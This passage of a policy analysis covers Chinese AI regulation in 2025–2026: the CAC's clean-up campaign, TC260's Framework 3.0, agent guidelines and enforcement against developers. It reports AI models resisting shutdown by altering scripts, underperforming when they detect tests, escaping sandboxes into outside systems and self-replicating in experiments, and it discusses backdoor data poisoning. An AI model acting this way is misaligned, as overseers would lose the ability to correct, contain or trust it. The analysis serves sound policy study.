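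- Four had put public figures' faces or voices into vulgar dances or kissing scenes to make money.
- Four had mass-produced violent, frightening or vulgar AI content.
- Four had shown children pregnant or fighting, or made disturbing cartoons for them.
- Three had promoted software that runs accounts automatically and imitates human comments.

A seventh group covers four websites and platforms that hosted AI agents with pornographic or otherwise harmful pictures, descriptions or conversations. The CAC said it had dealt with the 23 accounts under the law and the platforms' own rules, but it didn't specify the penalty for each. It described a range of penalties for AI service operators that refused to make corrections, without saying which of the four platforms had refused.

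Accounts on Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, and on Tencent's WeChat appear in all six groups. In the same notice, the CAC praised Douyin and Tencent for improving their detection systems. In these examples, it presented users as the violators and the platforms as partners in catching them. This makes sense if the platforms removed the posts promptly, though a platform can also profit from the traffic such accounts attract before it removes them.

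The improvements that companies reported also mostly concerned content. Ten major platforms expanded the databases they use to recognise faces, cloned voices and known violations, and together published 46 notices about their clean-up work. According to Xinhua, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo began rechecking apps already listed in their app stores. Rechecking addresses a weakness of the privacy drives, in which an app could change after passing review, but the CAC didn't report how often the stores do it.

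Zhejiang's officials examined each important local platform separately, advised it on compliance and urged it to improve its internal controls. Officials could use such meetings to discuss dangerous capabilities with developers, though the CAC's account gives no sign that any did.

Regulators publicly penalized unregistered apps in 2025, ByteDance just before the 2026 campaign, and small accounts and AI services during it. ByteDance is the only leading model developer among them, and it was penalized for failing to label content. The notices name only a tiny fraction of the products and accounts counted in the totals, so regulators may have warned other developers privately.

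### How the targets match catastrophic risks

The table below compares each target in the 2026 notice with the four main catastrophic risks: biological attack, chemical attack, cyberattack and loss of control. A direct match means the notice names the risk. An indirect match means the notice doesn't mention the risk, but officials could use the target to act against it.

| Target | Closest risk | Match | Reason |
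|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal uses of AI | Cyberattack | Direct | The notice names intrusion and sabotage of computer systems |
| Weak safety and filtering | Biological, chemical or cyber attack | Indirect | Guardrails can refuse dangerous requests |
| Training data | Biological or chemical attack | Indirect | Screening could remove dangerous technical material |
| Data poisoning | Loss of control | Indirect | Corrupted training data could give a model hidden behaviour |
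| Open-source security | All four | Indirect | Hosts must deal with "high-risk" datasets and models |
| Unregistered models | All four | Indirect | Filing tells officials which public models exist |
| Missing labels and all seven phase-two targets | None | None | These concern deceptive, offensive or fraudulent content and services |

One target is a direct match, and no reasonable reading of the notice would add a second. Five are indirect matches and eight don't match. Five is a generous count. A count limited to what the notice describes would probably drop unregistered models and training data, because the notice's examples in these categories concern paperwork, illegal content, rights over data and data quality.

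None of the 14 targets requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and none mentions a model that resists shutdown, hides its behaviour from its developers or copies itself without permission. The notice mostly covers services and content that reach the public, so it would probably not apply to a powerful model that a company used only for its own research, even though loss of control could begin with such a model.

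The notice comes closest to addressing loss of control when it mentions "deviations in value orientation" during a model's design, training and deployment. This resembles alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and the notice criticises developers for correcting these deviations poorly. But the harm it describes is the production of illegal and harmful information. A model could give officially acceptable answers to every political question and still act against its operators' instructions when working as an agent.

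**Cyberattacks.** The target on illegal uses covers cyberattacks of any scale, from a petty criminal's phishing email to an attack on a power grid. The CAC credits MiniMax with blocking requests for viruses and phishing software, both common tools of online crime. Blocking these requests is useful, and a company could extend the same controls to more serious attacks. But the CAC didn't report how many requests MiniMax had blocked, how many got through, or whether anyone had tried to get around the controls. Controls on a company's own servers also can't stop someone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published.

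Zhipu's conversation reviews, which look for users whose intent reverses over several turns, could also catch someone who starts with innocent questions about chemistry and gradually moves towards a weapon. The CAC doesn't mention this use, and a reviewer model would need to recognise the dangerous chemistry. With the right criteria, a control built for ordinary content could serve a catastrophic-risk policy.

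The most serious form of data poisoning plants a backdoor, so that a model behaves normally until a particular signal triggers different behaviour. Such a model could pass ordinary safety tests and then act against its operator's wishes. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) mentions backdoors as part of a covert Chinese industry.

The best-known Chinese cases are more mundane. The Chinese technology site Datayuan describes an undercover report, aired on state television's annual consumer-rights programme, about businesses that paid marketing firms to fill the web with articles containing chosen keywords. Chatbots then found the articles and recommended those businesses first. The industry calls this generative engine optimisation, or GEO. It can work when a chatbot searches the web for an answer, without changing the underlying model.

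The notice's remedies suggest that the CAC was thinking largely about this kind of manipulation. It criticises chatbots that don't cross-check their sources, warn users about risks or link to the pages they used. These steps would help a shopper judge a recommendation but wouldn't reveal a backdoor trained into the model. DeepSeek's anomaly detection is closer to the catastrophic concern, because it operates while the company collects and prepares data and is meant to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating the model. Whether it would catch a carefully disguised backdoor is unknown.

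The removal of nine open-source datasets shows that the CAC can act against material that developers share with one another. But the CAC didn't name the datasets or explain what was wrong with them. They could have contained pornography, politically forbidden text, stolen personal data or poisoned samples, so counting their removal as action against biological or cyber risks would be a guess. The July totals include no separate figure for open-source models, although the notice covers "high-risk" models as well as datasets.

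The campaign's broad wording would let officials act without a new rule if they discovered that a model gave detailed help with a pathogen. They could treat it as a safety failure, a source of harmful information or a high-risk open-source model. But they may not look for such a model, because inspectors working through a list of 14 problems have little reason to spend scarce time on one that isn't listed.

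The list of targets can grow quickly, though. State television broadcast its report on poisoned chatbot answers on 15 March 2026, and data poisoning was among the campaign's targets by 30 April. Between those dates, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warned that hostile foreign forces were using the technique to spread false information. The broadcast and the warning didn't necessarily cause the change, since the CAC may already have been planning it. But by the time the campaign began, data poisoning had become a consumer scandal and a political security issue as well as a technical problem.

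Dangerous biological knowledge in a model would be harder to show on television, and a failed safety test has no victims for reporters to interview. A warning from the security ministry might still put these risks on the list. In September, the CAC said it would next watch for new risks in AI-generated content and prevent AI misuse, while maintaining a good environment for innovation.

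## What Chinese policy says about catastrophic AI risk and what it requires

On 14 September 2026, twelve days after the CAC reported on the second phase of its AI campaign, TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a much franker account of what can go wrong with advanced models. It covers models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators and break into outside computer systems. The framework is guidance, so the authorities can't punish a company merely for ignoring it. Most of the rules they can enforce against AI companies deal with other harms.

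### Three editions in three years

TC260 has published a new edition of its AI safety framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), treated loss of control as a future possibility. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. Such a system might compete with humans for control.

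In the 2025 edition, Framework 2.0, TC260 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first. It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governance principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked this principle to threats to human survival.

Framework 2.0 also went further on weapons, with a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical ..." (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge gets out, regardless of what the AI itself does. TC260 feared that terrorists and extremists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a collection of documents before it answers.

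One of its countermeasures was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. This could help with open-weight models in particular, since developers can't control downloaded copies. But it wouldn't stop a model from retrieving a dangerous document that wasn't in its training data, which was the route TC260 had described. Someone could also train a downloaded model on the missing material.

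Framework 2.0 suggested addressing loss of control with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and said that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. It offered much less on open-weight models. TC260 warned that these models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its main remedy was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer call the proposed remedies unsatisfying, though they consider it significant that an authoritative Chinese document discussed the danger at all.

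The CAC guided all three editions of the framework. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the drafters of Framework 3.0 included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. Framework 2.0 lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements. Some large developers therefore helped describe these risks and would find it hard to claim they were unaware of them.

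### What Framework 3.0 adds

The biggest change in the 2026 edition is that TC260 now describes some of these dangers as having already happened. It writes in the preface that AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control, and calls for vigilance. The preface doesn't specify what developers should measure or when they should stop.

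TC260 is more specific about models that misbehave. It lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the technical faults of models, next to familiar problems such as invented facts. To complete a task, it writes, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, conceal its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A text box gives three examples from industry reports:

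- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done.
- Some models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems.

TC260 doesn't name the models. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when, according to The Straits Times, escaped OpenAI agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Chinese models have also got out of test environments. In August, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. (A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything else.)

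Listing such behaviour as a technical fault makes it a problem for engineers to find and fix now. TC260 also lists the larger worry, that AI might escape human control altogether, among AI's longer-term effects on society.

In the privacy drives, engineers suspected companies of switching off invasive functions while an app store was checking their apps. A model that recognises a test and performs worse on purpose could mislead inspectors even if its developer was honest, and could mislead the developer too. TC260 acknowledges that this behaviour casts doubt on the effectiveness of safety testing.

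Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI. In one scenario, demand on the system suddenly rose, and in another the agent was losing the computing resources it ran on. The researchers checked whether each agent recognised a need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a copy and confirmed that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The scenarios were designed to make copying useful, so the result doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

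**Cyberattacks.** Framework 3.0 describes three ways AI threatens computer security. People with little skill can now carry out complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language, or build attack tools that operate by themselves. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that keep changing. An AI agent with a legitimate task may also attack a system without being told to, because doing so would help it finish the task. TC260 says this could cause large incidents without warning.

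If an AI agent launches a cyberattack on its own initiative, the attack is also a loss of control. The 2026 campaign targeted people who used AI to break into systems, an approach that depends on having a person to find and punish. When no one directed the attack, officials would have to look at how the agent's developer trained it and what permissions its operator gave it.

TC260 grades AI risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, so that stricter measures can apply to greater risks. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that Framework 2.0 introduced these factors along with five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". Framework 3.0 keeps the three factors and has an appendix on grading principles.

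How officials combine the factors could decide whether the system identifies the most dangerous models. Suppose a company has a very capable model that only its own researchers use. On an invented scale of 1 to 5, it might score 5 for intelligence but 1 for scale and 1 for use. Averaging the scores gives 2.3, which sounds fairly harmless, but grading by the highest score gives 5. A system designed for public services could easily underrate a model that has no public users.

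An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot mainly answers questions. Framework 3.0 gives agents their own category of risk and a nine-page appendix on managing them, three times as long as the one on grading. The four types of agent risk in the main text are misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, hijacked or poisoned tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Companies that use agents already face most of these problems, but limits on permissions and a reliable way to interrupt a task would also help against an agent that people could no longer direct.

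### Innovation as the "first priority"

In the opening section of Framework 3.0, TC260 says governance should give equal weight to development and safety. It calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing safety risks the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点).

These phrases are hard to reconcile if a powerful model looks dangerous but nobody has proved it is. A developer could cite the first priority, and an official who wanted to delay the model could cite the end goal.

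The principles that follow suggest how TC260 would usually settle the matter. Officials should tolerate research and applications, and use regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies can make and correct mistakes. They should also act promptly against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. Companies can therefore generally proceed until someone identifies a serious risk. This approach is sensible for a faulty chatbot, but it depends on someone noticing the danger in time.

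In the same section, TC260 commits to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks, which implies that TC260 doesn't think such norms exist yet.

### How guidance can acquire force

State television asked Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, how companies would be brought to follow the framework, which isn't compulsory. In the interview, published by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen replied that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Wen also thought companies that followed it would win more trust from customers.

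Weak safety measures were one target of the 2026 AI campaign, but the CAC set no standard for how strong the measures had to be. An inspector could fill that gap by checking whether a developer had followed the guidance in TC260's framework, and officials could use the framework to explain why a company's precautions were inadequate. A penalty would still need a legal basis elsewhere, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

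In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer described the framework as drawing "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models. Crossing one of these lines would bring legal trouble only if a binding rule also forbade the conduct.

Enforcing a standard also requires the capacity to test for compliance. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, says there that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Wang's centre helped write the framework, so his statement is an unusually direct admission that the inspection system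 isn't ready.

### What binds AI developers

Beyond the filing requirement for public AI services, the main instruments from 2025 and 2026 do little about catastrophic risk. "None reported" in the table means published accounts mention no penalty. Regulators might still be able to punish the same conduct under another law.

| Instrument | Catastrophic risk it covers | Who applies it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
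| AI Safety Governance Framework | Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | Companies, voluntarily; regulators may use it as a yardstick | None |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law (2025) | None specifically | Government agencies | None for developers |
| Labelling rules and mandatory standard (2025) | None | The CAC and other agencies | Correction orders, warnings and penalties for staff |
| Emergency-response guidelines (2025) | Cyberattack, briefly | AI service providers, which report to regulators | None reported |
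| Ethics review measures (2026) | None specifically, but they cover high-risk research | Ethics committees and outside experts | None reported |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Loss of control over an agent | The CAC and partner agencies | None reported |
| Warnings about agents such as OpenClaw (2026) | Indirect at most | Cybersecurity authorities | None |

On 28 October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20, on AI. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the government promises in the article to support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter about what the state will do to promote cybersecurity. It creates no new duties for developers, so it wouldn't help regulators punish one that had failed to test a model for dangerous abilities. Regulators have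 used other parts of the law against AI companies, for example in the ByteDance labelling cases.

Officials have enforced the 2025 labelling standard, but a label on a chatbot's answer doesn't stop someone from using the answer to build a weapon.

**Emergency response.** In September 2025 TC260 published practice guidelines on how AI service providers should prepare for and handle incidents. Companies are supposed to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and contain incidents through measures such as suspending the service or retraining the model. They are also supposed to report significant incidents to regulators. Practice guidelines rank below laws and mandatory standards, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report one.

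TC260's guidelines divide incidents into harmful content, data security failures and cyberattacks. The examples of cyberattacks are mostly attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model. A model that escaped its test environment without leaking data or publishing anything would not fit easily into any of these groups. Concordia AI finds only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines and nothing on other dangerous misuse or on loss of control. But it thinks the reporting channels could later be used for more serious risks, which seems reasonable, since a company that already knows whom to call would lose less time in an emergency.

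On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies issued final rules on ethics reviews of AI research. Universities, research institutes and companies must have a committee review projects before they begin, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final rules dropped that exception.

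These rules could reach research on a model that the public never uses, which content campaigns can't. But an internal committee judges its own employer's projects. A company may also pay an outside centre to do the review, although the same centre can't do both reviews of one project. Two government-linked institutes plan to write supporting standards on assessing ethical risks and on reviewers' skills. Unless these standards cover dangerous capabilities, a committee could approve a risky project after checking only privacy and discrimination.

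### Rules and warnings on AI agents

Policy on AI agents has moved fastest from general principles towards specific instructions. OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, attracted so much attention in early 2026 that Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings about such agents. Concordia AI calls these warnings ad hoc. They could alert users to a danger, but they don't oblige developers to change their products.

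In May the CAC and partner agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

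Of the instruments in the table that bind or instruct developers, these guidelines come closest to addressing loss of control. "Operational" probably refers to something smaller than AI competing with humanity for power, such as an agent that deletes files or spends money against its owner's wishes. But the remedy is partly the same, because someone has to notice the behaviour and be able to stop it. The guidelines would be more useful if they specified how quickly an operator must be able to interrupt an agent, and required a test in which the agent had a reason to resist interruption.

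TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them to be written within a year or two. Concordia AI expects a general security framework for agents to come first. The report mostly deals with near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another, but it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

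The CAC weakened a requirement in its other new rules of 2026, on AI companions, before finalizing them. The draft required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user mentioned suicide. The final version requires providers to "take necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC didn't simply give way to industry, since it tightened the protection of children at the same time. But human takeover is expensive for a service with millions of users, and similar duties for agents might meet the same objection.

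### What senior officials have said

In his opening address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for close attention to AI's inherent and secondary risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. Xi had mentioned loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but in connection with future technologies in general.

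Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that the speech called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can release. Arcesati is more cautious, because "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and it isn't clear that leaders share the international worry about models that pursue goals of their own.

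Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group links the change to China's progress in AI. While Chinese models lagged, decision makers could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate only their uses. Now that they are near the frontier, the risk is more immediate, and China needs to look responsible to the foreign customers and governments it wants to attract. Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

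State Security Minister Chen Yixin described a different threat in an essay on 13 September, the day before Framework 3.0 came out. According to The Straits Times, he warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security overall. This concern about catastrophic cyberattacks from abroad supports better defences, and perhaps more capable Chinese models to run them, but gives officials much less reason to restrain a Chinese developer.

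Other parts of the government have also mentioned catastrophic risks. A brief in AI Safety in China on 10 September 2026 reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI. A year earlier, a Chinese vice foreign minister had warned the UN Security Council about terrorists misusing AI. According to AI Safety in China, China's official arms control white paper mentions the combination of AI and chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses, but leaves out other AI-related weapons risks and cyber misuse.

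Biological risk therefore appears to get less official attention than cyberattacks. The state security minister has written about attacks on infrastructure, TC260 devotes a separate part of Framework 3.0 to them, and the 2026 campaign listed them among its targets. No instrument in the table is known to require developers to find out whether their models could help someone make a pathogen.

### Where political security ranks

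Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI regulations, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They don't expect Framework 2.0's coverage of weapons and loss of control to change that.

The emergency-response guidelines set four levels of severity, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The example for the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below. Officials aren't limited to these examples, and a devastating cyberattack could also reach the top level, but people preparing for emergencies tend to rehearse the examples they are given.

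Framework 3.0 mixes the two kinds of concern. TC260 worries about both models that deceive their evaluators and models that produce illegal information, which includes forbidden political content. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A developer could therefore claim to be improving AI safety, in TC260's sense, by filtering its chatbot's answers more strictly or switching to Chinese chips.

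Chinese leaders' concern with political security may also lead them to pay attention to catastrophic AI risk. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Leaders this concerned about their own authority have a strong reason to take such a system seriously. Officials might move quickly if they came to see an uncontrollable agent as a political threat, though they could then put most of their effort into controlling what it says in public.

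### A preview of binding rules

Sheehan and Singer argue that Framework 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. There is some evidence for this so far. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some standards on labelling took effect over the next nine months. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Similar American guidance usually takes much longer to become binding, if it ever does.

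The agent standards are the next test. A foreign ministry official also told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted model AI laws. The latest draft, from Nanjing University in April, would ban the use of AI for terrorism and put systems that could set off "systemic risk" in a high-risk class.

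In a *Science* article summarised by Concordia AI, lead drafters of the two earlier model laws and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek say that misused open-source models could pose "extreme risks", and suggest treating the most capable models more cautiously. They also want Chinese developers to be more open about their safety measures and give evidence for them. Because employees of two leading developers co-wrote the article, industry may oppose such rules less than expected.

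But the standards that became binding after the first framework covered labelling, a content problem that regulators already knew how to police. TC260's quick work on labels doesn't show that it could turn a warning about biological weapons into a testable requirement at the same speed. Legislation may take longer still. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive AI law, one because conditions weren't ripe and the other because a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

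### Concern without enforcement

Others think the frameworks have changed what officials discuss much more than what they police. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese authorities remain focused on information security and political content, and that leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. It predicts that proposals about loss of control will make little progress. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

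According to Concordia AI, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The ranking came out before Framework 3.0, in which TC260 reported that models had already resisted shutdown. That report makes it harder to justify the ranking on the grounds that loss of control is unlikely in the near term.

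Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly editions also help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy while other bodies take on larger roles. An agency can gain influence by describing a risk before it has any means of reducing it. But this motive wouldn't make the framework empty, since the CAC would probably gain more influence from standards that companies had to obey.

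A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the government had raised AI safety as an issue but hadn't decided its position, which fits most of the evidence up to early 2026. Since then, Xi has spoken publicly about loss of control, the CAC has issued guidelines on agents, and TC260 has described models deceiving their testers. These changes make binding rules on agents and cyber misuse fairly likely. No one has yet reported a penalty against a Chinese developer for failing to control a model or to test it for dangerous abilities.

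## How leading AI developers are treated

Chinese regulators could be lenient toward DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu by writing undemanding rules, or by writing demanding rules and not enforcing them. There is good evidence that the rules are undemanding, but much weaker evidence that regulators overlook violations, partly because the rules require so little that these companies have few opportunities to break them.

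### How the 2023 measures softened

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version came out in July and took effect on 15 August. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang compares the two texts and finds that the CAC dropped many of its strictest demands.

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
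|---|---|---|
| Systems not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Accuracy of training data and output | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | No deadline |
| Misconduct by users | Providers must suspend or end the service, even for breaches of social ethics | Providers may warn users or limit functions, and only illegal acts count |
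| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |

The draft rule on training data would have been especially burdensome. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that officials first wanted every source of training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Many early Chinese models relied on foreign open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia pages that China censors. The rule would have set companies back by months while they trained new models without that material.

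The CAC kept control over political content. Providers must still uphold core socialist values, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and filing before launch. Other public services can launch without either.

The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry, co-signed the final measures. Zhang reads the result as a compromise in which officials who wanted to promote AI prevailed over those who wanted strict control. Zhang quotes a Chinese legal scholar who called "the failure to develop AI" the biggest threat to national security.

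### Models that the public never uses

The exemption in Article 2 matters most for catastrophic risk. The measures don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. In Zhang's reading, this also exempts many tools for business customers.

Suppose a developer trained a model that was very good at planning cyberattacks and used it only to write the company's own code. Under the measures, the company would have nothing to file until it launched a public service based on the model. By then, its researchers might have been using the model for months and given it broad access to the company's computers. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could start acting against its operators' instructions.

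Other rules still apply inside the company. Breaking into someone else's network is illegal whether a person or an AI system does it. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that the 2026 ethics measures also require a review of some research, though institutions mostly review themselves. Officials can ask a company privately what it is building. None of this gives them the routine view of a powerful internal model that filing gives them of public services.

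A general AI law could close the gap, but China doesn't have one. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules after the 2023 measures. The CAC has since added binding rules on labels and AI companions, but they don't cover internal development.

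China has instead built separate rules for particular uses. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI grew from local pilot projects into national standards. This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that can fail on a small scale first, as when a city limits a self-driving trial to certain streets. It works less well for published models, because a city can't limit their use to its own residents.

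### Zhang's explanation and the replies to it

Zhang argues that the Chinese state has little commitment to strict AI regulation because it is deeply involved in the industry. It promotes AI through national plans and invests billions of yuan in AI companies, mostly through government funds. It has supplied facial-recognition companies with data and buys their products for policing, transport and finance. American limits on chip exports and the weak economy of 2023 gave officials further reasons not to burden developers.

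Lenient rules can also lead to lenient enforcement. Chinese officials and judges have wide discretion and depend on superiors for promotion, so they look for signs of what the leadership wants. When the final text of a rule is much softer than the draft, they can reasonably conclude that nobody wants them to be strict. Zhang calls this the "expressive" power of law, meaning its effect on what people expect, as distinct from the effect of its penalties.

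Zhang expects the government to respond decisively once a risk is clear and present. But the most serious AI risks are uncertain, so leaders may recognise one only when it is too late to reverse the harm.

The comparison of the two texts is strong evidence that the rules softened. Zhang's evidence about why they softened is weaker, because much of the article's material on the state as supplier and customer concerns facial recognition, and the companies that now lead in large models have different products and customers. A better test would be whether regulators treat developers with state investors more gently than those without after similar violations. State support also didn't protect Ant and Didi during the earlier platform crackdown.

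A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) describes China's AI rulemaking as less strategic. Mid-level bureaucrats, academics, engineers, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies argued over the details, and the rules on algorithms and synthetic media grew out of the Party's long-standing worries about online content. On this account, the CAC may have softened the 2023 measures because experts explained that some demands were impossible to meet, such as guaranteeing that a language model's answers are always true. This explains the changes on accuracy and retraining better than it explains the exemption for internal systems, which the CAC could have regulated.

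Others doubt that China is lenient. Some industry experts thought the long list of duties would hold back Chinese AI, and in 2024 Zhang described China as the only country that required a licence to launch generative AI services. Officials also acted quickly in 2023. They told Tencent and Ant to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, and Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect. But blocking ChatGPT protected Chinese developers from their strongest competitor as well as supporting censorship, so it is weak evidence that officials were strict with domestic companies.

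Political control is the clearest exception to leniency. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Zhang accepts this, describing strict information control alongside rules that favour industry. The disagreement is therefore mostly about other areas, including dangerous capabilities, on which even the draft of the 2023 measures required little.

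### Who gets punished

The table below lists the publicly known actions against AI providers in 2025 and 2026. It leaves out actions against ordinary users and platforms that only spread AI-made content.

| Provider | Size | Violation | Agency | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot apps of Zhipu and Moonshot (May 2025) | Leading developers | Collecting personal data beyond what users had allowed or the app needed | Police ministry's test centre | Public naming |
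| Three AI apps in Shanghai (2025) | Not reported | Opening to the public without filing | Shanghai cyberspace office | Not specified |
| Face-swapping app in Zhejiang (2025) | Not reported | No security assessment | Zhejiang cyberspace authorities | Removal from app stores |
| Generative AI services in Shanghai (2025) | Not reported | No security assessment; pornographic, violent and other illegal output | CAC in Shanghai | Corrections, and suspension during a review |
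| ByteDance's Jianying, Cat Box and Jimeng AI (April 2026) | Very large | Missing labels on AI content | CAC and its local office | Talks, corrections, warnings and penalties for staff |
| StepFun's AI assistant (August 2026) | Start-up that trains its own models | Lack of safeguards such as encryption | National computer-virus centre | Public naming |
| Four sites hosting AI agents (September 2026) | Not reported | Pornographic or otherwise harmful content | CAC | Not specified |

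Li reported the Shanghai suspensions in June 2025, so they may overlap with the three unfiled apps. The table lists no fines and no action against DeepSeek or Alibaba over their models.

At first sight, small operators appear to lose their services while large developers get guidance. The only providers known to have lost access to customers are unnamed, whereas regulators held talks with ByteDance and gave it a chance to make corrections. Li also describes regulators in Beijing asking AI companies to improve their filing, training data and content monitoring, which sounds more like advice than punishment. Officials in Zhejiang also advised important platforms individually.

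But the violations were different. A provider that launches without an assessment has skipped the main check on public AI services, so suspending it until it completes one is a natural remedy. A missing label is easier to fix while the service keeps running. ByteDance's case led to warnings and penalties for staff, but no reported suspension. Leading developers also have lawyers and compliance staff to handle filing, so these companies seldom give officials a reason to shut them down. The table would show favouritism only if it included a small company that lost its service for the same kind of labelling failure.

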